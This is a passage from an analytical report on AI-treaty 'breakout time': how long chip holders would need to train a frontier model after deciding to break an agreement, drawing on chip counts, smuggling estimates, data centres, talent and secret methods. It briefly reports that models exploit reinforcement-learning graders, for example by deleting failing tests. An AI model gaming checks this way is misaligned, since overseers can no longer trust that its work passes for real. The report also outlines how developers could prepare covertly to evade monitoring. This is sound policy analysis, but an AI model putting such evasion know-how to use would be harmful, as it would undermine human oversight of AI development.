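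Breakout time is measured from the decision to break out, which outsiders rarely see. They might instead see a breach, such as chips missing from a declared site or a run that exceeds the limit, or receive a formal notice of withdrawal, which has a definite date.

Breakout time depends on the starting point chosen. Suppose a company needs three months to prepare its data and code and two months to train the model. Its breakout time is five months from the decision. If monitors notice only when training starts, they have two months to respond. Reporting those two months as the breakout time would mislead anyone who then subtracts the time needed for detection, because the two months already exclude it.

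A withdrawal date is clearer but doesn't always settle when a breakout began. Treaties such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty let a state leave if it explains the extraordinary events that forced it to do so. North Korea announced that it was leaving, but Finke notes that the United Nations doesn't recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. In an AI agreement, one side could believe that the breakout period had started while the other argued that the agreement was still binding. A state could also start training secretly before it gave notice.

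Preparation makes it hard to say when a developer decided to break out. If the same company has its data and code ready before it decides, its breakout time falls from five months to two, with no change in its chips and perhaps no breach of the agreement. Under the MIRI draft, it could do training runs below 10^22 FLOP without telling anyone, although the ban on research would limit what it could legally try. Finke sees a similar problem with agreements that have a fixed expiry date, because developers who expect no renewal could spend the last months getting ready. A government may also approve the preparation while it is still undecided about the run, just as some governments hedge with nuclear technology.

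A breakout estimate is safer if it assumes that the holder has made every preparation the rules allow, much as the IAEA does with its conversion times. A second, longer estimate can cover a holder that has prepared nothing. The difference between the two shows how much time an enforceable ban on preparation could add.

### What an estimate should state

A breakout estimate means little unless it specifies:

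- who is breaking out, and how many chips they control;
- what they start from, including the models they already have, the preparation they have done and the date;
- what model or capability stops the clock, with a range for the FLOP it would take;
- whether they act openly or in secret.

For example, an estimator might ask how long a cloud company with 100,000 H100e would need to reach OpenAI's Critical level if it decided to do so today, had its training code and data ready but no model of its own, and used all its chips openly.

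## Counting the chips and calculating the training time

An AI breakout estimate starts with the number of chips the holder could put into one training run. Most public figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that calculates them from chip makers' accounts, analysts' estimates and its own study of large data centres. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025. Buyers need time to install chips, so only about 16 million were running if installation took three months, or about 12 million if it took six.

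The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the largest holders at the end of 2025. The figures for owners come from *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) and those for AI developers from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Holder | H100e | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | about 14 million | Chips they own, including those they rent out |
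| Google alone | about 5 million | The same |
| Chinese companies | about 1 million | Chips they own, without smuggled chips or chips rented abroad |
| OpenAI | 1.7 million (1.3–2.2 million) | Chips it uses, nearly all rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million (1.0–2.5 million) | Its share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million (0.8–1.7 million) | Chips it uses, nearly all rented |
| Meta's frontier laboratory | 1.0 million (0.6–1.6 million) | Its share of the chips Meta owns and rents |
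| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 0.6 million (0.55–0.7 million) | Chips it uses, mostly its own |

Adding up the rows would count many chips twice, because Anthropic rents most of its chips from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records a similar mistake. In April, Epoch AI removed about 1 million H100e, 5 percent of the world total, because it had counted some of Oracle's chips again under "Other".

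These counts also go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the capacity that chip makers add each quarter has been doubling every nine months, and total capacity grew about 2.6-fold in a year. An estimate that used the end-2025 figures today could be too low by a factor of two or more.

### Which chips a holder could use

Which chips to count depends on who is breaking out. A company that owns chips can redirect them by cutting off its customers. Google says about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, so it has a lot to redirect. A government can order companies on its territory to redirect their chips, or seize them.

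A government could also seize chips that it hosts for foreign firms. Epoch AI lists an Oracle data centre in Batam, Indonesia, with about 84,000 H100e. It also lists a larger site planned for the United Arab Emirates, where the Emirati company G42 will own the chips and OpenAI will use them. Epoch AI expects that site to have 250,000 H100e by December 2026 and 2 million by the start of 2028. Those chips belong in an estimate for the Emirates if the government could find people to run them, and in an estimate for OpenAI only if G42 would keep them running for OpenAI during a breakout.

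Rented chips are useful for cheating in secret, because a party can pass off a training run on them as ordinary work. They are much less useful in an open breakout, because the cloud company can close the account. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100e are available to rent commercially. American export rules generally let Chinese companies rent chips outside China, so a Chinese developer may have access to far more compute than Chinese companies own. It could lose the rented part within days if the US government objected.

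For an open breakout by China, an estimator should count the chips in the country, whoever owns them, and leave out those rented abroad. Epoch AI's import data, published in October 2026, come closer to this count than its ownership data do. They show that about 10 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in China, including chips China makes itself, and 72 percent in the United States.

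### Chips smuggled to China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have brought many in anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e had reached China this way by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of all the compute in China.

Epoch AI combined two estimates of the AI computing power smuggled to China. One tracks chips leaving the legal supply chain, starting from indictments and press investigations that allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100e. Two cases account for almost 90 percent of that. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company that passed it on to China. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported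 at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

Epoch AI reduces these numbers because most of the allegations haven't been proven in court and some of the chips may never have reached China. The Supermicro indictment explicitly states only that $510 million of servers arrived, although it implies that most of the servers in the case did. Epoch AI then divides by the share of smuggling that becomes known, which it estimates at about 25 percent, and gets a median of about 530,000 H100e.

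The other estimate multiplies the number of dealers selling banned chips in China by how many each one sells. It builds on work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank that found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Epoch AI assumes there were between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It adds an allowance for buyers who bypass the dealers and gets a median of about 700,000.

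The two medians are close, but both depend heavily on guesses. Nobody has measured what share of chip smuggling is detected. Epoch AI based its estimate of 25 percent partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considered values from 10 to 80 percent. That range alone changes the answer by a factor of eight.

The published range is also probably too narrow. Its low end is 290,000, but the two estimates it combines have low ends of 180,000 and 230,000. Epoch AI says that averaging the two estimates narrows the range. Some of the same chips may appear in both sets of evidence, so the estimates aren't fully independent. A cautious estimator could use 180,000 to 2.3 million, which covers both ranges.

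Later evidence supports the view that smuggling is large. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

### The training-time formula

Once the estimator has a number of chips, one formula gives the time they need for a training run:

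*days = FLOP needed ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × 86,400)*

A day has 86,400 seconds. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, and utilisation is the share of peak speed that a real training run achieves.

Epoch AI's largest published estimate for a training run is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. At 35 percent utilisation, 100,000 H100e do about 3 × 10^24 FLOP a day and would need about 165 days for a run of that size. A stock of 500,000 H100e would need about 33 days.

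Developers have experience with runs like this. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for between 90 and 165 days. At 35 percent utilisation, 100,000 H100s would perform almost exactly 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 165 days.

Frontier developers may have moved well past that size by now. Grok 4 was still the largest known run in an undated Epoch AI summary, apparently written in spring 2026, and there seems to be no public FLOP estimate for any of the closed frontier models released in 2026. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors, each worth roughly two and a half H100e. At 35 percent utilisation, 100,000 of them would do about 7 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days and twice that in 180. Outsiders don't know how long the run lasted, so they can't say which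 figure is closer.

Developers in normal times also hold back chips from large training runs, but a government that had decided to break an agreement could accept the loss of customers and use those chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an Epoch AI researcher who estimated that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips. OpenAI had about 500,000 at the time, and he thought it would be "pretty irresponsible" to tie up around half of them for three months, because the company needed them for customers and experiments.

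### Links, memory and post-training

The 35 percent in the formula is a reasonable figure for a well-run cluster of good chips, and many holders would do worse. During training, thousands of chips split the work and constantly exchange results. Chips sit idle when the links between them are slow or their memory can't supply data fast enough.

The H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, has the same peak speed as the H100 at the 16-bit precision common in training, but worse memory and slower links between chips. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed a utilisation of 15 to 35 percent for runs on H800s. At 15 percent, the 165 days of training would become 386.

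The H100e unit adds another uncertainty. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that H100e compares chips by their peak speed at 8-bit precision, which uses shorter, less exact numbers. The 10^15 in the formula is the H100's speed at 16-bit precision, so H100e overstates the 16-bit speed of chips that are especially fast at 8-bit work. But a developer who can train in 8-bit gets more computing from the same chips. Denain and Wu use a peak of about 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second for such runs, which would cut the 165 days to about 109. Epoch AI also warns that the rated speed of Huawei's chips, which now supply most of China's new AI compute, may not match their real performance.

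Chips also fail with age, so a count of everything sold since 2022 includes some that no longer work.

Post-training, the further training of an existing model, is harder to fit into the formula. Today it is done largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the developer rewards the successful attempts. The chips spend most of that time running the model to generate attempts, which uses much less of their peak speed. Denain and Wu put utilisation for reinforcement learning at 5 to 20 percent in one place and 1 to 10 percent in another.

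Suppose reinforcement learning uses a fifth of the 5 × 10^26 FLOP and runs at 10 percent utilisation. On 100,000 H100e, training would then take 248 days, compared with 165 if all of it ran at the main training run's utilisation. The main run would take 132 of those 248 days, and reinforcement learning would take the other 116, nearly half.

Newer chips may run AI agents better than their H100e count suggests. Epoch AI has started to measure how well chips do this, accounting for memory and interconnect as well as computing speed. By that measure, the world's capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold in H100e.

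Post-training also weakens the connection between FLOP and capability. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than the older GPT-4.5, probably because OpenAI had found that post-training could improve a model with less compute than a larger pre-training run. If an estimate uses the FLOP of the largest past run as the requirement, a developer with good post-training methods could reach the same capability sooner than estimated.

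### Experiments take more compute than the final run

Before the run that produces a finished model, a developer tests many ideas on smaller models, generates training data and trains models that it never releases. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, but only about a tenth of that on the final runs of the models it released. The estimate is based partly on documents shown to investors that September, so their figures for the last quarter of the year were projections.

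Denain and Wu found something similar at two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Final runs took about 23 percent of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI. Denain and Wu caution that these aren't shares of FLOP, since experiments use chips less efficiently. But shares of spending are more useful for a breakout estimate, because the price of renting a chip depends on the rental time, which makes them a fair guide to shares of chip time.

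If a breakout needed as many experiments as OpenAI ran, the whole programme would take 100,000 H100e about 1,700 days (more than four and a half years). At MiniMax's share, it would take about two years. Both figures are probably too long. OpenAI's research budget covered several released models and work on later ones, whereas a breakout needs only one model. A follower can also skip experiments whose results it knows from published papers, rumours or the behaviour of other companies' models. MiniMax's higher share fits that explanation, but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

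The holder might also have done its experiments before deciding to break out. The formula's 165 days apply to a holder that has finished them, and the 1,700 days apply to one that has to repeat everything a leading developer does. Most real holders would fall somewhere in between, and an estimator has to explain where they place the holder and why. If the holder could use its chips for customers but not for research before the decision, the longer figure deserves more weight.

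### Better methods lower the FLOP needed

The FLOP figure in the formula is the compute a model took when its developer trained it, so an estimator has to lower it for later years. Barnett's range of a 3- to 60-fold fall each year covers competing estimates of about 3-fold, about 6-fold, and 16- to 60-fold. The table applies each estimate to the 5 × 10^26 FLOP run after one year, at 35 percent utilisation.

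| Yearly fall in FLOP needed | FLOP after one year | Days on 100,000 H100e | Days on 500,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 × 10^26 | 165 | 33 |
| 3-fold | 1.7 × 10^26 | 55 | 11 |
| 6-fold | 8.3 × 10^25 | 28 | 5.5 |
| 16-fold | 3.1 × 10^25 | 10 | 2 |
| 60-fold | 8.3 × 10^24 | 3 | about half a day |

The choice of rate therefore matters more than most errors in counting chips. The disagreement is probably partly about what to measure. The rate for training a model from scratch to a given general ability can differ a lot from the rate for one skill, such as solving mathematics problems, that post-training improves quickly.

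Past models give a rough check. According to leaked data cited by Transformer, OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days on about 25,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip about a third as good as an H100. At 35 percent utilisation, that comes to about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 appeared 21 months later, did better on most tests and took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, an eighth as much. This implies that the compute needed fell a little over threefold a year, and the true rate must have been higher because DeepSeek-V3 was the better model.

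The same check makes the fastest rates look doubtful. At 60-fold a year, a developer in late 2024 could have trained a model as good as GPT-4 with about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which 100 H100s could do in a week. Nobody is known to have come close to that from scratch.

Rates of 3 and 6 therefore seem best for a central estimate of training from scratch, with 16 as a pessimistic case. This could change if AI systems speed up research, and the check is weak evidence about developers who start from a strong existing model. Estimates of breakout time some years into an agreement also depend on whether progress continues at the usual rate. A ban on research might slow progress if governments could enforce it.

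Better training methods and a larger chip stock both shorten training time, and their effects multiply. If the FLOP needed falls threefold in a year and the holder's stock grows 2.6-fold, training time falls from 165 days to 21. Analysts should therefore date their breakout estimates and recalculate them at least once a year.

### Three common errors

Mistakes in the calculation tend to make breakout look faster than it would be. For example, Google owns about 5 million H100e. A careless estimator could divide 5 × 10^26 FLOP by the peak speed of all those chips and conclude that Google could train a Grok 4-sized model in 28 hours.

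**Taking peak speed for real speed.** At 35 percent utilisation, the 28 hours become a little over three days.

The calculation treats Google's chips as one cluster, but they are spread over many sites. The largest Google site that Epoch AI listed in May 2026 had about 310,000 H100e, which would need 53 days for the run. Google may have larger sites, because the list covers only a minority of the world's chips. It could also spread the run across several sites, which Epoch AI names as an option for developers who can't make their runs any longer, but slower links between the sites would lengthen the run somewhat.

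The same error is worse with smuggled chips. If all 660,000 H100e in Epoch AI's median estimate were in one place, they could finish the run in 25 days. One dealer told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. A buyer with 300 H100s would need about 150 years. The Chinese government could collect the chips, but that would take time and be hard to hide.

The time needed for the whole programme includes experiments as well as the final run. If the experiments took nine times as much computation as the final run, Google could use its scattered chips for them, because small experiments can run at separate sites. The remaining 4.7 million H100e would finish them in about a month, or longer if some experiments had to wait for the results of others. With the 53 days for the final run, the total is about three months.

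## What chips alone do not supply: sites, power, people, methods and data

The three-month estimate for Google depends on its powered and cooled buildings, staff who already train large models, unpublished methods and years of collected data, as well as its chips. A buyer with 5 million H100e still in crates would have the same stock but a much longer breakout time. An estimator has to work out how long the holder would need to get each missing item, and whether the holder could get it before deciding to break out.

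### Buildings, cooling and power

Ordinary data centres need new cooling equipment before they can house AI chips. The chips sit close together so that they can exchange data quickly, which concentrates their heat. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack elsewhere. Fans can cool an ordinary rack, but AI racks need liquid running through metal plates on the chips and large machines outside the building to get rid of the heat.

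Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), a profile of SpaceXAI's biggest site in Memphis, estimates that 278,000 H100e there drew 239 megawatts (MW) in October 2025. At that rate, 100,000 H100e need about 86 MW, or roughly 110 MW with cooling and other overheads. Older or less efficient chips need more. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia where 81,000 H100e of Huawei chips have 170 MW, about two and a half times as much per H100e as the Memphis chips drew.

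By Epoch AI's figures, a gigawatt (1,000 MW) is about 0.2 percent of US electricity generation, 0.1 percent of China's and 3 percent of Britain's, so a large country can spare that much. Delivering it to one site is harder. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely 2026) gives 18 to 24 months for constructing the building in most American markets, but an average of four years for getting grid power to it, up from 12 to 18 months in 2022. In northern Virginia, a 100 MW connection, roughly what 100,000 H100e need, now takes seven years on average.

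Epoch AI has estimated how these lead times grow with the size of a project.

| What a developer has to do | Spending on compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy tens of thousands of chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre | $10–30 billion | 1–3 years |
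| Build a very large power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Expand a chip factory | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time. Someone who already has the chips can leave out the time it takes to get them, but still has to allow time for the building and its power.

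Companies in a hurry have beaten these times. xAI took 122 days to build its first Memphis cluster, Colossus, with over 100,000 H100s, inside a closed factory, although others had told the company it would take two years. When Epoch AI dates new sites from satellite pictures, it allows 150 days between a finished roof and the start of operation, to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. The 122 days are therefore a good guide to how fast a very determined company can equip an existing building, but a holder starting with an empty field would need longer.

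Finke's four-month notice period would therefore fit a rival that has chips and a suitable building, but a rival with a site already running needs none of that time.

The follow-up site, Colossus 2, is the best-documented larger project. Workers began clearing land next to an existing building at the end of February 2025. The site had 278,000 H100e running by mid-October, less than eight months later, and 1.1 million by June 2026. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that xAI reached 200 MW in six months, while firms such as Oracle and Crusoe took about 15 months on other large clusters.

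xAI missed its own target for Colossus 2, which was to reach a gigawatt of total power one year after construction began. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) used that projection as the low end of its range of 1 to 3.6 years for data centers to reach a gigawatt. If total power is about 1.3 times what the computers draw, as Epoch AI assumes, Colossus 2 passed a gigawatt between early April and mid-June 2026, 13 to 15 months after construction began.

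xAI got power quickly by installing gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. CRE Daily's *Colossus 2 Becomes Fastest Growing AI Data Center In The World* describes this as sidestepping permit rules, and reports a growing backlash from regulators. A government that had decided to break out could go further, by waiving permits or cutting off other users of electricity.

Most of this work can happen before any decision to break out. Before training anything, a company can get its permits, order transformers (which take two to four years to arrive) and build an empty hall with power and cooling. It can also convert an older site. Meta's Prometheus site began in 2017 as a conventional data centre, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), and Meta started converting it for frontier AI in early 2025.

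### One large site, many small ones, or a warehouse

Training a model requires much faster links between chips than running it does. Scher and colleagues suggest using this difference for verification, because chips connected by low-bandwidth cables could run models for customers but couldn't train a large one, at least with the algorithms of 2025.

A company with 100,000 H100e running in one building on a fast network can start training as soon as its team is ready. If the chips are in crates, the company needs a site, which takes four months at best and one to two years normally. If they are in one building but on a slow network, it needs a new network. Installing one should take less than the 150 days Epoch AI allows for a full fit-out, because the racks, power and cooling are already there.

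If the chips are spread across 20 sites of 5,000 each, the company could use them for experiments and probably for much of the reinforcement learning, which mostly consists of running the model. The main training run would be harder. Epoch AI expects most companies to keep training at single sites for the next two years, because those sites are growing fast enough. Companies have therefore had little reason to perfect training across many sites, but a cheat would have a strong reason to do so. Barnett lists progress in distributed training as one way governments could lose control, since it would make small, unmonitored clusters useful.

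Few holders have a large running site. Epoch AI listed these as the largest in late November 2026. The table adds Horinger for comparison.

| Site | Owner | H100e | Power for the computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
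| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 81,000 | 170 MW |

At 35 percent utilisation, Colossus 2 could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in 11 days, while Horinger would need about 200. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach only 141,000 H100e by early 2028. China's total stock is much larger, so how the chips are spread across sites matters a good deal for a Chinese breakout.

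### People who have done it before

A large training project needs people who can run it, as well as chips and a site. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to the frontier. Scher and colleagues had earlier estimated that the top companies had about 5,000 technical staff. They counted 2,708 contributors listed for six models, including 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5 and 470 for GPT-5, then raised the total to allow for companies such as Anthropic that don't publish comparable lists.

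They think a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to building a frontier model. David Luan, the head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, said in a 2025 interview that there were fewer than 150 people to whom he would give a huge compute budget for building one.

A breakout needs only one team, though. The DeepSeek-V3 paper lists 199 contributors, and the papers for two other strong Chinese models, Qwen3 and Kimi K2, list 177 and 168. Author lists are a rough guide, since they can include people who did little and omit the staff who ran the data centre. Still, they suggest that about 200 people with the right experience, or 4 percent of the 5,000, could carry out a breakout. Three such teams in China alone are also hard to reconcile with Luan's figure, unless he meant a higher standard than building a model near the frontier.

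Much of what these people know isn't in papers. Some of it is about how to keep a huge machine running for months. Glenn K. Lockwood's *LLM training at scale* lists silent data corruption among the problems, in which a faulty chip returns wrong numbers without reporting an error. Unnoticed errors can spread into the weights, and the team then has to decide which saved copy to restart from. In ordinary training the chips work in step, so one failure can also stop all the others. Methods that let the others continue are still new.

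A team also needs to know what to train. Scher notes that many ideas that work in small experiments do badly in large runs, so a team must judge which ones to trust before it commits 100,000 chips for months. Extra staff don't help much with this. According to Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, a company can easily enlarge the teams that acquire data and write tests, but it seems impossible to enlarge the group that makes the final decisions about a model's design and data.

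Experience with one kind of chip only partly carries over to another. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs. Estimates of breakout time should therefore allow extra time for a team that has to switch from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's in a hurry.

The talent pool could extend beyond the AI laboratories. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) looks for machine-learning researchers among 3 million consultants, using LinkedIn CVs and a work trial lasting several days. It may well find good engineers, but a trial that short can't show whether someone could keep a three-month training run going.

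There seems to be no published estimate of how long it takes to turn good engineers into a frontier team, so the main question is whether the holder of the chips already has one. An American or Chinese AI company does, and it could keep the team through a pause by having it maintain existing models, which the MIRI draft would allow. The team's skills might still fade if the pause lasted many years. A state without such a company would have to hire abroad, and it might lose those staff during an open breakout if their home governments ordered them back, just as it might lose rented chips. Barnett thinks other governments could notice the hiring for a secret breakout, because the pool of qualified people is so small.

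People may also refuse to do the work. Scher guesses that if governments made frontier research a crime, the effort going into it would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative. The guess is plausible for private groups, but it is little help in predicting what would happen under a government that ordered the work itself, because its researchers would not face prosecution at home.

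### Unpublished methods

Companies also keep some of their training methods secret. These algorithmic secrets include better ways to arrange the calculations inside a model and reinforcement learning recipes that waste fewer attempts. A chip holder without them would need more compute to train the same model, or more time to rediscover the methods. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) observes that leading companies are publishing fewer papers about their improvements. Barnett and Scher think companies probably protect these secrets less well than they protect model weights.

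Rediscovering methods can take little compute. Scher reports a study by Barnett, which found that inventors had developed about half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 on less than 8 H100e. The MIRI draft would let anyone keep up to 16 H100e outside monitored sites. It would ban the research, but inspectors couldn't rely on finding the chips. Checking that an idea still works at large scale takes far more compute, and some of the most important improvements behave differently in small and large runs. So a holder could quietly prepare many candidate methods before a breakout, but would still need time on its big cluster to find out which ones work.

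Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* gives some evidence on how fast methods spread after OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later. The first equally good model that outsiders could download, Meta's OPT-175B, came after 23 months. OpenAI had described GPT-3 in a paper, so these intervals mostly measure how long other companies took to assemble the chips, people and code, or to decide that it was worth the effort.

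Secrets can last for months when a company tries to keep them. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* notes that OpenAI kept its first reasoning model, o1, quiet for 10 months, and finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. It adds that companies now tend to release models soon after finishing them, because of competition. Rivals don't learn the method from a release, but they learn that something works, which saves them from searching in the wrong place.

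Recent gaps between developers are shorter. In Fast Company Middle East, the MIT researcher Shayne Longpre puts open-weight models three to six months behind the best closed ones, and Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. These gaps are poor measures of how long a method stays secret, because they also reflect differences in chips, and a follower can narrow them by training on a stronger model's outputs without learning its rival's methods.

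If the leader stopped advancing, a follower that did no research of its own would close half the gap in a little over five months and 90 percent in about a year and a half, at the rate Gan assumes for learning from a leader.

Some methods may hardly spread at all. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), a study of how developers with small budgets catch up, points out that an innovation can depend on one company's combination of models, hardware and agent software, so copying it might do little for anyone else. It still predicts catch-up in the long run as long as the whole field keeps sharing some progress. A treaty that banned publication would reduce that sharing, so the methods a holder already had when the treaty began would matter more.

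Methods can also spread through theft. *Lock Down the Labs*, from Situational Awareness, calls algorithmic secrets and weights the two assets that AI companies most need to protect, and cites the arrest of a Chinese national for stealing AI code from Google. A thief can copy written methods in seconds, but the experience needed to make them work moves with people, and employment law does little to stop that. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that trade-secret law doesn't cover an employee's general skill and know-how, and that 47 percent of top AI researchers in 2022 had been undergraduates in China.

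### Text, code and training tasks

A language model's main training run uses an enormous quantity of text and code. Much of it is on the public web, so any holder of chips can start with the same raw material. Developers differ in how they prepare it, for example in how they remove duplicates and junk, how much code or mathematics they include, and what new examples they write with an existing model. Companies also have data that others can't collect, including records of how customers use their products.

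Reinforcement learning needs tasks instead. A developer builds an environment, which might be a copy of a software project with a bug in it, and a grader that checks whether the model has fixed the bug. If the grader is poorly designed, the model can learn to pass without fixing the bug, for example by deleting the failing test. Scher and colleagues note that current models exploit unintended solutions like this despite their developers' best efforts. Building good environments therefore takes people who know how models exploit graders.

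There seems to be no good public figure for how long it takes to build a full set of environments. Judging by Interconnects' point about headcount, money can probably shorten the job, since many people can write tasks in parallel with help from existing models. A holder can do nearly all the data work before a breakout, using few chips and leaving little for an inspector to see. A company that sells a coding assistant would collect much of this material anyway, since it needs tests to check its product.

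### The longest chain sets the time

Adding up all these durations gives far too long a breakout time, because the holder can do many tasks at once. Engineers plan such projects with the critical-path method. They list the tasks, how long each one takes and which others must finish before it can start. The project takes as long as its longest chain of dependent tasks, called the critical path. A delay on that path delays the whole project, though other tasks can slip a little without affecting the finish date.

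Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100e at scattered sites, has an empty building with power, and decides to train a model of Grok 4's size from scratch. The two training times below are rounded from the previous section. The other durations are invented for illustration.

| Task | Can start after | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble the team | the decision | 2 |
| Equip one large site | the decision | 6 |
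| Collect and clean text and code | the team | 4 |
| Run experiments on scattered chips | the team | 5 |
| Build reinforcement-learning environments | the team | 6 |
| Main training run | the site, data and experiments | 4 |
| Reinforcement learning | the main run and the environments | 4 |

The durations add up to 31 months, but the company could finish in 15 because some steps overlap. The critical path is two months for the team, five for the experiments, four for the main run and four for reinforcement learning. Equipping the site in four months instead of six would not shorten the total, because the main run would still have to wait for the experiments. If the company also had to put up the building, and constructing and equipping it took 18 months in all, the site would be on the critical path and the total would rise to 26 months.

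Extra chips shorten the project less than the training formula suggests. With 500,000 H100e, each of the two training steps would take a little over three weeks, but the team would still need eight months to get its environments ready, so the whole project would take almost nine months. No number of chips could bring that below eight months. A company that had finished everything except training before deciding to go ahead would need eight months with 100,000 H100e and seven weeks with 500,000.

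A large data centre usually opens in stages, so a holder can begin training in the first finished hall. Colossus 2 had 278,000 H100e running eight months before it had 1.1 million. But tasks also run late, and a step that depends on three others must wait for the slowest. When two chains of tasks take almost equally long, as the site and the experiments do here, the project finishes later on average than a calculation from average durations would give.

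Delaying the main training run can lead to an earlier finish if methods keep improving. Epoch AI thinks there are economic reasons not to train for longer than about nine months, and a similar limit applies to a breakout. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, waiting gives an earlier finish when the run would otherwise take longer than about 11 months. At sixfold a year, the limit is a little under seven months. A holder with few chips may therefore do best to spend the first months on better methods, but waiting doesn't help a holder that can't get the improvements.

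### Do these bottlenecks last?

Some writers expect these requirements to hold followers back for years. Epoch AI argues that lead times can't be shortened enough to avoid slowing the growth of compute, and the argument about proprietary methods in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* also supports this view. Others think the obstacles are weak. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that breakthroughs soon spread across companies and borders as people change jobs, and *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* doubts that controls on such information would work for long. If they are right, a prepared holder of chips might need only weeks to break out.

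How long sites would delay a breakout depends on who is breaking out. Epoch AI's argument is about how fast a company can enlarge its stock, perhaps tenfold, whereas a breakout starts with chips the holder already has. The owners of the five largest sites have no physical lead time. A holder with its chips in crates would need months, not weeks, since the fastest project on record took four months even with a building available. Epoch AI concedes that massive spending backed by political will, like an AI "Manhattan Project", could shorten lead times, but says there is little evidence on how much.

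A leading AI company already has the people, methods and data it needs, because it trains models as its ordinary business. If OpenAI could use the whole Abilene site, the main run and reinforcement learning for another model of Grok 4's size would take about three and a half weeks. The claim that breakout would take weeks is therefore correct for a model of that size, though this is an undemanding goal for a company that has already released GPT-6 Astra. A dangerous model that needed ten times as much compute would take eight months on the same site, almost all of it for training.

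Breakout time is hard to estimate for a newcomer, such as a government that seized a large foreign-owned data centre on its territory. It would have a site and power but no experienced team. The evidence that secrets spread in a few months comes from companies that already had such teams, so it is weak evidence for this case. The 23 months that outsiders waited for a model like GPT-3 may be a closer comparison, though perhaps nobody was trying hard for some of that time. A range of one to three years seems reasonable but very uncertain. The lower end would apply if the government could hire a few dozen people who had done the job before.

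The protection also weakens over time. A ban that covers only large training runs would still let a company equip an empty hall, clean data, build training environments and keep a team in practice on small models. After a few years of this, a company like the one in the example could have cut its breakout time from 15 months to the eight months that training takes, without adding any chips.

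## Starting from an existing model instead of from nothing

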